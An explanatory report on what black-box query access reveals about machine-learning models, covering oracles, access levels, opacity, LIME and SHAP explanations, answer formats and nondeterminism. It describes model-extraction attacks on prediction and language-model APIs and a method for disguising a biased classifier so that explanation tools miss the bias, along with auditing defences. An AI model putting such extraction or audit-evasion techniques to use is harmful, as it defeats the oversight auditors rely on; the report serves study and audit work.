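# Black-box access to machine-learning models: what queries and answers reveal

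## What black-box access to a model means

Black-box access to a machine-learning model means being able to send it inputs and read its outputs without seeing its parameters, code or training data. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot has this kind of access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it typical of current third-party evaluations of AI systems. In everyday speech, people also call a neural network a black box in a different sense, meaning that its workings are hard to follow, which can be true even for someone who has all its parameters.

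### Models, training and prediction services

A model is a function that takes an input x, such as a row of figures about a loan applicant or a stretch of text, and returns an output. The output may be a class such as "approve", a score, or, for a language model, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In their survey *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write the function as h_θ(x), where θ is the parameters, a list of numbers that specify one function from a large family. During training, a learning algorithm works through examples with known answers and adjusts θ to shrink the gap between h_θ(x) and the right answer. The developer usually freezes θ when training ends, and the model then computes h_θ(x) for new inputs.

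An invented loan scorer makes this concrete:

score = sigmoid(2·income − 3·debt + 0.5), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the bank can read the score as a probability of repayment. Income and debt are in rescaled units, so zero and one are sensible values for them. The architecture, meaning the shape of the formula, is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. The parameters are 2, −3 and 0.5. If the bank had trained the model on other repayment records, the parameters would have been different but the architecture would have been the same.

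The bank could give its partners the formula as a file. It could also keep the formula on its own server and let partners send in applicants and get scores back, usually for a fee, through an interface called a prediction API (application programming interface). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied this distinction to the cloud services of the day. It called a model white-box if customers could download it and run it locally, and black-box if they could reach it only through the query interface. Amazon and Google offered only black-box access, and Google did not even disclose which training algorithm it used.

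### The oracle

The cleanest version of such an interface is an oracle, written O. A query x goes in, an answer O(x) comes out, and the querier learns nothing else. Three queries to the loan scorer produce this transcript:

| Query (income, debt) | Answer |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 |
| (0, 1) | 0.076 |

The querier has only these rows. The numbers 2, −3 and 0.5 stay on the bank's server, and the report later uses algebra to work out how much the rows reveal about them.

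"Nothing else" is a strong assumption, which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spell out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They suppose that the company's interface is a "perfect oracle" that, given a prompt p, returns y = O(p) and leaks no information about the model beyond what follows from the pair (p, y). The adversary cannot, for instance, learn anything from how long the answer took or from other details of how the company built the interface. The adversary can still infer whatever the answers allow, and Carlini and colleagues recover some of a commercial model's parameters this way.

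The word "oracle" comes from Alan Turing. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, a paper dated June 1938, he imagined having some unspecified means of solving a class of mathematical problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said only that it could not be a machine. He then described o-machines, which follow a fixed table of rules like any other computing machine, except that in one internal state the oracle answers a yes-or-no question and the answer determines what the machine does next. This let Turing study what a machine could do with the answers without considering where they came from. Machine learning kept this separation, although its oracles are machines running on somebody else's server.

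Engineers used the phrase "black box" in connection with radar work during the Second World War, and it later passed into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of that field, devoted a chapter of his 1956 textbook to the subject. He asked the reader to imagine a sealed device of unknown origin with switches to flip and dials to watch. The experimenter tries the switches, writes down what happens and looks for regularities. In Ashby's view, everything that anyone can learn about the device is a re-coding of that written record, which corresponds to the transcript in the loan example.

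Researchers in machine-learning security adopted the idea in earnest around 2016 as a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do. Tramèr and colleagues note that learning theorists had long studied "membership queries", in which an algorithm picks inputs and learns only their labels. Tramèr and colleagues extended this work to services that charged for answers. In the same year, Papernot and colleagues described the "oracle attack", in which an adversary explores a model by sending it carefully built inputs and observing the outputs.

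### What the label leaves open

The two 2016 papers use "black-box" differently. Tramèr and colleagues apply it to someone who knows a model's architecture but can otherwise only send queries, since their black-box adversary "may or may not know the model type". Papernot and colleagues reserve the word for attackers with no knowledge of the model, and count even partial information about the model or its training data as white-box. The US standards agency NIST (2025) would put someone who knows only the architecture in the "gray-box" category. NIST lists query access among an attacker's capabilities and treats knowledge as a separate dimension, but then defines black-box attacks largely by how little the attacker knows.

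The word "black-box" covers four separate facts about the querier, and it is better to state each one.

One way black-box access varies is in what the querier is allowed to see. The bank's interface might return 0.622, or it might return only "approve". Another *SoK*, by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and classifies them partly by this difference, with settings that range from the predicted label alone to a confidence score for every class. The difference matters a great deal, for reasons that need their own discussion.

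It also matters whether the querier chooses the inputs. A clerk who reads over a loan officer's shoulder also collects pairs of inputs and scores, but can see the score for no income and no debt only if such an applicant walks in. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, where the querier supplies the exact numbers the model receives, from indirect queries, where the service first converts raw material into those numbers. Indirect queries are a middle case between choosing the inputs and only observing them. The conversion is generally many-to-one. If a service reduces a document to word counts, two documents with the same words in a different order reach the model as the same input. If a loan service calculates "debt" from an uploaded bank statement, a querier who wants the score for (0, 1) must first find a statement that converts to (0, 1).

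Access also differs in whether a query can depend on earlier answers. With non-adaptive queries, the querier fixes the whole list x₁, …, x_q before seeing any answer. If queries are adaptive, the querier can use all the earlier query-answer pairs to choose each xᵢ, which can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a service recognises 1,024 income levels, answers only "approve" or "refuse", and approves everyone at or above some cutoff level, so the top level always passes. An adaptive querier can find the cutoff in 10 queries by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and ruling out half the possibilities. A non-adaptive querier needs 1,023 queries, one for every level but the top, because two neighbouring cutoffs give different answers at exactly one level. Adaptivity can be unnecessary for other models and richer answers. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions,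 the loan scorer's model family, with random queries that they could have fixed in advance, but their method for decision trees used each answer to choose the next query.

The last is what the querier knows beforehand. In the loan example, the querier knows that the model takes two numbers, and may know or guess that it computes a weighted sum and a sigmoid, but didn't learn any of this through the interface. Such prior knowledge is easy to overlook in work that is otherwise strictly black-box. Carlini and colleagues assume no knowledge of the parameters, yet their method relies on knowing that the last step of a language model multiplies a shorter list of internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for each token. Suya and colleagues go further and grade the quality and quantity of the data an attacker already has.

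Whatever the interface permits, the querier also has a query budget, usually limited by money and time. Carlini and colleagues count the tokens sent and received, which determine the bill, and the time the whole attack takes, since most providers cap the number of queries in a given interval. The two can conflict, because packing more tokens into each query saves time but costs more money. In 2016 the minimum price on Google's service was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so the 1,023 non-adaptive queries of the cutoff example would have cost about fifty cents, and hardly anyone would have bothered to find a way to use fewer. Under a cap of 50 queries a day, however, those queries would take three weeks, while the adaptive approach would take an afternoon. A budget can also be effectively unlimited. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model that runs on the querier's own hardware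 and answers every query. It runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the model's parameters.

### From watching to full inspection

Access, considered separately from prior knowledge, comes in degrees. The table follows the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), with a row at the top for someone who only observes.

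| Access | What the querier can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Observed samples | Read pairs that other people's use happens to produce | Answers to any input that nobody sent |
| Oracle (black-box) | Choose inputs and read the answers | Parameters, code, internal activations |
| Grey-box | Query, and read some inside information such as activations or sampling probabilities | The rest of the inside, gradients included |
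| De facto white-box | Run any computation on the model, including gradients, through a controlled interface | A copy of the parameters to take away |
| White-box | Read and copy the parameters and compute everything inside | How the developer trained and tested the model |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. For the query (0, 0), a grey-box version of the loan scorer might return both the score, 0.622, and the weighted sum before the sigmoid, 0.5. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as an input or a parameter changes, and they are available only at the two white-box levels. There the querier could also compute that the score at (0, 0) rises at a rate of 0.470 per unit of income. The gap in the bottom row is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of internal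 tests. An auditor can have a lot of this information and still be able only to query the model.

"Grey-box" is used less consistently than "black-box" or "white-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs) as grey-box information. Carlini and colleagues treat an interface that returns them as black-box, which is more convenient for studying what answers reveal. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as having the logs and configuration of a deployed system without the weights. Knowledge of the architecture is also hard to classify. An auditor who learns it from the owner has grey-box access, but a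 querier who guesses it because most language models share the same general design has black-box access and prior knowledge. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a result should state what it assumes about the architecture and not rely on the label.

Charnock and colleagues also argue for recording an evaluator's time separately from model access and background information. Evaluators often have little time. For example, the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

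### Real services are not oracles

A commercial language model departs from the ideal in several ways at once. A rough formula for its answer to a query x is

y = G(f_θ(t)(s, x), r)

where s is text that the operator adds to the input, r is a random draw, G is whatever the service does to the output before sending it, and θ(t) is the set of parameters in use at time t. The querier controls x and sees y.

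The added text is usually a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words. Two products built on the same model can therefore answer the same question differently, and the answers alone may not show whether the instructions or the parameters are responsible. According to *AI Forensics*, a company deploying someone else's model can inspect the system prompt, but an outside regulator cannot unless the holder cooperates.

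Filters cause a similar confusion. Many services run separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs, so a refusal could come from the model or from a filter. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot use queries to study these filters separately from the model.

A text service typically draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same query can return different answers. Estimating how often a given answer occurs requires repeating the query, so this randomness mostly adds expense. After n independent repeats, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true frequency. With p = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05 after 100 repeats, and halving it takes 400 in total. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on commercial products may prevent evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

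Silent updates are harder to allow for. If the provider puts a new version behind the same address, a transcript from a month of work mixes answers from two functions without showing where the change happened. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have sustained access to a fixed version. Providers also change the interface. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to make it harder, so anyone who repeated the experiment afterwards would have been querying a different oracle.

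Response times, by contrast, give the querier extra information. An answer that takes longer to arrive may reflect a longer computation, and sharing hardware with the model can reveal even more. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues in which an adversary on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. A method that works on a perfect oracle may therefore fail on a noisy, filtered service. A proof that no oracle query can reveal some fact also doesn't protect the owner if the server's timing reveals it.

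## A hidden model and a hard-to-understand model are different things

The bank's loan scorer is a black box to its partners only because the bank withholds access. Anyone who saw the formula could learn how it works in a minute. A large neural network can be a black box in a different sense. It is opaque, meaning that people find it hard to understand even with full access.

A model can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations.

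| | Easy to follow | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A three-question decision tree on a bank's server | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic sold through an API |
| Parameters published | A short scoring rule for the risk of re-arrest | Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024 |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. If the bank emailed its tree to the partners, they could see how it reaches every answer. If Anthropic had shared Claude 3.5 Haiku in full, outsiders would have been in the same position as Llama's users. They can compute anything they like inside the model, but they still have to make sense of 405 billion numbers, which would take nearly 13,000 years to read at one per second.

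The scoring rule comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). The rule adds points for youth and for several kinds of arrest record, subtracts one for anyone aged 40 or over, and converts the total into a probability of arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which the table converts to 73.1%. The percentages match sigmoid(score − 1), so the rule belongs to the same family as the loan scorer. A learning algorithm chose the points, which shows that a machine-learned model need not be hard to understand.

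### How leading texts use the term

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, proprietary, or both. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives much the same definition. An appendix to Rudin's paper separates the two types. People at least know which variables a complicated public model uses and what form it has, but they may not even be able to query a simple proprietary one. Rudin's example of the latter is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests it would be easy to interpret if its owner published it.

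Rudin mixes the two types again in the main argument. Rudin uses COMPAS to illustrate the dangers of an "overly complicated" model, because clerks have to enter more than 130 factors and make typing mistakes. Later, Rudin classes it as secret but not complicated. Rudin also complains that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. Publishing the formula would let judges see the omission, but it wouldn't prevent the typing mistakes.

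Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, whose calculations at scale don't match the way people reason. Secrecy limits access to a model, while the other two limit understanding of it. Technical illiteracy also depends on the reader, since a defendant who can add up points may not understand a sigmoid function.

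Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that some papers call incomprehensible models black boxes, and argues that "interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. The strictest sense Lipton considers is simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. A looser sense requires only that each part of the model make intuitive sense, but those intuitions can mislead. For example, the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. Lipton also argues that no family of models is interpretable by nature. The tree in the table is easy to follow because it has three questions, but a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

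In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the literature often calls networks black boxes because nobody fully understands them. They restrict the term to models that can only be queried, which suits a study of queries.

### What publishing the weights leaves to do

Publishing a model's weights ends black-box access, but the model remains just as hard to understand. Interpretability research tries to make models easier to understand, and its most detailed methods need the weights because they read and alter the model's activations.

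Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the model remained mostly opaque to them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and used it to trace how internal features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, led to particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model took an intermediate step, and someone with only the API could not have run the test. But the researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

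Rudin prefers to avoid the problem by building models that people can follow from the start. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin argues that we can expect such results elsewhere because finite data often permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. The argument is persuasive for tables with meaningful columns, which supply most of the evidence. It helps much less with language models, for which nobody has found a similarly simple substitute. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define even for images.

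### Explaining a model through its answers

Some methods try to explain a model without examining its internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best known, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a simple model to the black box's answers near a single input.

Suppose a partner of the bank wants to know why the applicant (1, 1), with one unit of income and one of debt, scores only 0.378. LIME first creates variations on the applicant and queries the bank for their scores. Four will do here:

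| Query (income, debt) | Answer |
|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.426 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.332 |
| (1, 1.1) | 0.310 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.450 |

It then gives each variation z a weight π(z), which is larger the closer z lies to the applicant. Finally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(O(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where O(z) is the black box's answer and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features that g may use. The four variations are equally far from the applicant, so their weights are equal and the best straight-line fit has slopes of (0.426 − 0.332)/0.2 = 0.47 for income and (0.310 − 0.450)/0.2 = −0.70 for debt. The explanation is that debt pulls this applicant's score down faster than income pushes it up.

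LIME draws the variations at random, often by the thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues report a running time for 5,000 variations. At Google's minimum price in 2016, that many queries would have cost $2.50 per explanation. For text, the method deletes words from the original document and fits a weight to each word. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the sampling itself adds uncertainty.

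The other popular approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents a version called SHAP, in which the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the score starts at 0.622. Adding income raises it to 0.924, a gain of 0.302, and then adding debt lowers it to 0.378, a loss of 0.546. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, though here both orders happen to give the same figures. The contributions sum to −0.244, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. In practice, people use a background set of records instead of a single baseline, and with many features they estimate the average because there are too many combinations to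 query.

Explanations like these can reveal real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Anyone with query access could have found this fault.

The explanation describes how answers change near one input, but not how the model computes them. For a richer applicant at (4, 1), the score is 0.996 and the slope for income falls to about 0.008, although the bank's formula multiplies income by 2 for everyone. A lookup table with the same scores would get the same explanations as the formula.

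The same gap can lead people to accuse a model of more than the evidence supports. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin would call these explanations "summaries of predictions", which is more accurate.

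### A biased classifier with a harmless explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner can exploit the gap on purpose. LIME and SHAP change features without much regard for which combinations occur in life, so many of their queries don't look like real people. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these synthetic records and built a classifier with two modes:

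e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f was as biased as possible. For the COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants it predicted reoffending for every African-American defendant and for nobody else. The harmless model ψ used a feature unrelated to race. The researchers repeated the experiment with crime rates in US communities, again using race, and with German credit records, where f used only gender and ψ used an existing loan feature. These are the results with a single harmless feature:

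| Data | Explanations shifted to the harmless feature, LIME | Same, SHAP | Decisions on real records that still matched f, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version aimed at LIME matched f on every real record, but in the communities data, the version aimed at SHAP differed from f on a quarter of decisions. Classifiers built to fool LIME also did not fool SHAP, which is a reason to run both.

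An auditor could detect bias this extreme without any explanation method. The disguised classifier must still discriminate against real people to be useful to its owner, so submitting real records and counting the answers by race would immediately reveal the bias. The experiment therefore undermines LIME and SHAP as evidence of fairness much more than it undermines querying in general. Subtler bias would be harder to find by counting, especially where legitimate features are correlated with race.

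Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, use the difference between real and synthetic records to detect the owner's concealment. The auditor collects real records and queries the model on them, then checks whether the model's answer for each synthetic record agrees with its answers for the most similar real ones. Widespread disagreement suggests that the model has a second mode for synthetic records. In their tests on real-world data, the method detected the concealment and restored the hidden features to the explanations.

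Other defences make the synthetic records more realistic, so that the detector has more trouble telling them from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a variant of SHAP that compares an applicant with similar people, and a variant of LIME that works only on discrete data and needs an expert to write constraints by hand. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several more defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) examines the same two-mode classifier. Most of these defences require the auditor to know what real data look like, which the interface doesn't reveal.

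### The case for one word

The distinction may seem unimportant to someone subject to a decision. Lipton argues that for people to contest automated decisions, an explanation must make claims that could turn out false and offer a way to change the decision if they do. A secret points system gives a defendant no claims to check, and a published network with billions of parameters gives the defendant nothing usable either. Both leave the defendant equally unable to contest the decision, so it is reasonable to use one word for that situation.

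The two problems also reinforce each other. Rudin observes that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, so its owner has a reason to complicate it.

Using one word for both problems does harm because they have different remedies. If clerks mistyped 1% of the 130 factors in COMPAS forms, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. A defendant with the form and the formula could find the mistake, recalculate the score and take the result to a judge. The defendant could also point out that the score ignores the seriousness of the charge. If a large language model had recommended detention instead, publishing its weights would let an expert rerun it on a corrected file, but the expert still couldn't show the judge which considerations had produced the recommendation. Doing so would require better interpretability research, or a court that insisted on a simpler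 model.

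## How the form of the answer changes what a query reveals

LIME could explain the score of the applicant (1, 1) only because the bank returned decimal scores. All four variations in that example scored below 0.5, so a bank that answered only "approve" or "refuse" would have refused them all. LIME would then have fitted slopes of zero, as if neither income nor debt mattered, even though the model was the same.

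### One applicant in seven formats

Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Its interface could answer the query (1, 1) in any of these ways:

| Format | Answer for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| One bit: the querier picks a threshold, here 0.3 | Yes, the score is at least 0.3 |
| Class label | Refuse |
| Top score | Refuse, 0.622 |
| All probabilities | Approve 0.378, refuse 0.622 |
| Logit | −0.5 |
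| Sampled text | "Refuse" about 62% of the time, otherwise "approve" |
| Sampled text with its log-probability | "Refuse", −0.474 |

If a model has two classes, the top score also reveals the other, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If a model with ten classes returns its top three scores, the querier can calculate the sum of the other seven but not each one. Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities. A model with several classes turns its logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ). Adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to a shared additive constant.

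Sampled text is hard to rank against labels because how much it reveals depends on the number of samples. A single sample reveals less than a label, since it may be "approve" even when the model gives "refuse" a higher probability. Repeated samples gradually reveal those probabilities, whereas the label for (1, 1) is "refuse" however often the querier asks.

### Paying for precision with extra queries

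A querier who gets answers in a less informative format can often combine many of them to learn what a richer format would reveal. One method is bisection, as in the earlier example of the 1,024 income levels. With income fixed at 1, the bank approves at debt 0 and refuses at debt 1, so the label must change somewhere in between. The querier tries 0.5 (approve), 0.75 (approve) and 0.875 (refuse), each time keeping the half of the range where the label changes. After ten queries, the remaining range runs from 0.8330 to 0.8340, a width of 1/1,024. The true boundary is at about 0.8333, where 2 − 3·debt + 0.5 = 0.

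This locates the boundary but doesn't show how steeply the score changes across it. A scorer with parameters 20, −30 and 5 would return the same labels everywhere. A querier who can also move the threshold can tell the two apart. Asking whether (1, 1) scores at least 0.5 (no), 0.25 (yes) and 0.375 (yes) narrows the range around its score of 0.378 just as quickly. Carlini and colleagues recovered hidden logits in a similar way, using a setting that lets customers raise or lower the logit of a chosen token.

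If the interface returns only sampled text, the querier can estimate a probability from how often each answer appears, but this is much slower. By the standard-error formula given earlier, estimating a probability of 0.378 with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 235,000 draws. One more decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many draws, whereas bisection on the threshold would need only three or four more queries. Rare answers are even harder to estimate, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million draws, and a single appearance gives a very poor estimate.

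Attaching a log-probability to each sampled token removes most of the need for repeated sampling, because one appearance gives the token's probability exactly. The querier still has to wait for the token to appear. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the wait by using a high temperature and prompts that make many next tokens plausible. Temperature divides every logit before the draw, so higher values make unlikely tokens more common. At temperature 2, the loan scorer's logit for (1, 1) becomes −0.25 and the chance of "approve" rises from 0.378 to 0.438. At temperature 0, the service always picks the most likely token, so sampled text reveals no more than a label does.

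### How many bits an answer can carry

There is a limit to how efficient any such method can be. If an answer can take K values, then q answers can form at most K^q different transcripts. Adaptive querying doesn't raise this number, since each answer still leads to at most K continuations. To tell N possible models apart, the querier needs at least N transcripts, so

q ≥ log₂(N) / log₂(K)

An answer with K possible values carries at most log₂(K) bits. Bisection reaches this limit, since ten yes-or-no answers single out one of 1,024 intervals. Sampling falls far short because each draw is mostly noise.

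A network with 1.2 million 32-bit parameters contains 38.4 million bits. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, so recovering every parameter exactly takes at least about 11.6 million queries. If the interface returned ten 32-bit logits instead, each answer could carry 320 bits and the minimum would drop to 120,000 queries.

The calculation assumes that the querier can't rule out any setting of the parameters in advance. If the querier knew that the developer had stored each parameter in 4 bits, the minimum would fall to about 1.4 million labels. The calculation also assumes a perfect oracle and a querier who wants to recover every bit. Accepting a 50% chance of failure reduces the information needed by just one bit, but accepting a copy that behaves almost the same can reduce it much more. Because the bound is only a minimum, it doesn't show that any method succeeds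 with 11.6 million queries. If two settings of the parameters always produce the same labels, no number of queries will distinguish them.

### Checking a classifier with one bit per example

Reconstructing hidden scores can be wasteful when the querier only wants to know how good they are on average. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) asked how much an evaluator can learn from one threshold query per example. They focused mainly on calibration. The loan scorer is calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay.

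The method is easiest to follow for the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's score and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. For each past applicant, the evaluator draws a threshold T uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and asks whether the score is at least T. If the applicant repaid and the answer is no, the evaluator records 2(1 − T). If the applicant defaulted and the answer is yes, the evaluator records 2T. Otherwise the evaluator records zero. Suppose the applicant (1, 1), whose score is 0.378, repaid. The true penalty is (1 − 0.378)² = 0.387, and averaging 2(1 − T) over the thresholds above 0.378, with zeros for the rest, gives the same figure. A single entry is a poor estimate of an applicant's penalty, but averaging the entries over many applicants gives an accurate estimate of the Brier score.

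For this measure, the random threshold adds a variance of at most 1/3 per example. With 1,000 examples, that by itself adds a standard error of no more than about 0.018. Log-loss, another common measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, and it can take many more examples to estimate precisely. If an applicant with a score of 0.001 repays, the random threshold adds a variance of about 950. Plaud and colleagues reduce this variance by drawing thresholds more often near 0 and 1, where confident mistakes lie.

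Measuring calibration error also takes more examples when each answer is only one bit. The evaluator assigns each example one of several fixed thresholds and compares groups with neighbouring thresholds to estimate what happens between them. With N examples, the bound on the mean squared error falls as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the evaluator can see the scores. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about 316 times as many examples with one-bit answers and about 32 times as many with scores. Simulated data followed both rates closely. A better one-bit method may exist.

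For a language model, the evaluator asks for answer A or B at temperature 0 and adds −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit of A. The model then answers A exactly when its probability for A is at least t. Plaud and colleagues tested this method on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, so they could check the results against the true probabilities. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They split each four-option MMLU question into four binary ones.

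At one query per example, the method estimated calibration error far more accurately than asking the models to state their confidence. Extracting the logits took about four or five queries per example to match that accuracy. The researchers also used the bits to fit a single temperature that corrects over- or underconfidence. Averaged across the models and datasets, fitting it on 1,024 questions achieved over 98% of the improvement that full access to the probabilities would have given.

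These results are strong for a format that reveals so little, but they cover only two-way answers and require an adjustable threshold. Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers have removed the setting that adjusts logits. Plaud and colleagues cite OpenAI documentation, consulted in August 2026, that still describes it. An auditor would have to check whether the particular model accepts it.

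### What a commercial interface returns

In September 2026, *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses API, listed text as the ordinary output and log-probabilities as an option. Users who choose the option get a log-probability for each token in the answer and can also get a list of likely alternatives. This is more than the norm Ellis and colleagues describe, which is one log-probability for the token the model produced.

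Some models don't offer every answer format, mainly reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an API error stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, includes a user's table of which models accept which controls. Reasoning models generally accept neither temperature nor top_p, a control that restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. GPT-5.2 accepts both when the customer sets its reasoning effort to "none". GPT-5.6 also has a "none" setting, according to OpenAI. The forum threads report users' tests of particular models, so a querier needs to repeat those tests on the model in question.

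According to OpenAI's reference page, a customer can receive a model's intermediate reasoning in encrypted form and send it back in the next turn of a conversation, but can't read it. The customer can also request a generated summary, but it may leave out steps that mattered.

Hidden reasoning changes what a log-probability would mean even where the interface returned one. If r is the hidden reasoning, the probability of an answer a is

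P(a) = Σ P(r)·P(a | r)

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning that the model might write. A log-probability on the visible answer gives only P(a | r), for the one chain that the model happened to produce. A model could give "refuse" a probability of 0.99 after one chain and 0.01 after another. To find out how often it refuses overall, the querier has to go back to repeated sampling.

### Why identical queries get different answers

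Answers to the same query can vary even at temperature 0, which removes the random sampling that explains most of the variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and a different order can change the last digits of its logits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how such differences can flip the choice between two tokens with nearly equal logits. The model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

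Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order to batching. A server processes requests from several customers together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The answer therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the querier can neither see nor control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem. A common alternative explanation is that a graphics chip runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The Thinking Machines post argues that this is wrong for language models in ordinary use, and reports that the same large matrix multiplication gave identical results each time when repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip.

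A forum summary with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and got 80 different completions. After the lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This is convincing evidence about the cause, but testing one prompt can't establish how common the problem is. The effect on test results can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

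*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these differences as shifts in the token probabilities, which can occur even when the text stays the same. A querier who records log-probabilities should therefore expect their last digits to vary. In bisection, rounding differences matter only near the decision boundary. At debt 1, the loan scorer's logit is −0.5, much too far from zero for a rounding difference to change the label. But every bisection converges on a debt of about 0.833, where the logit is almost zero. Beyond some point, further queries return noise, and the querier has to repeat each one and take the majority answer.

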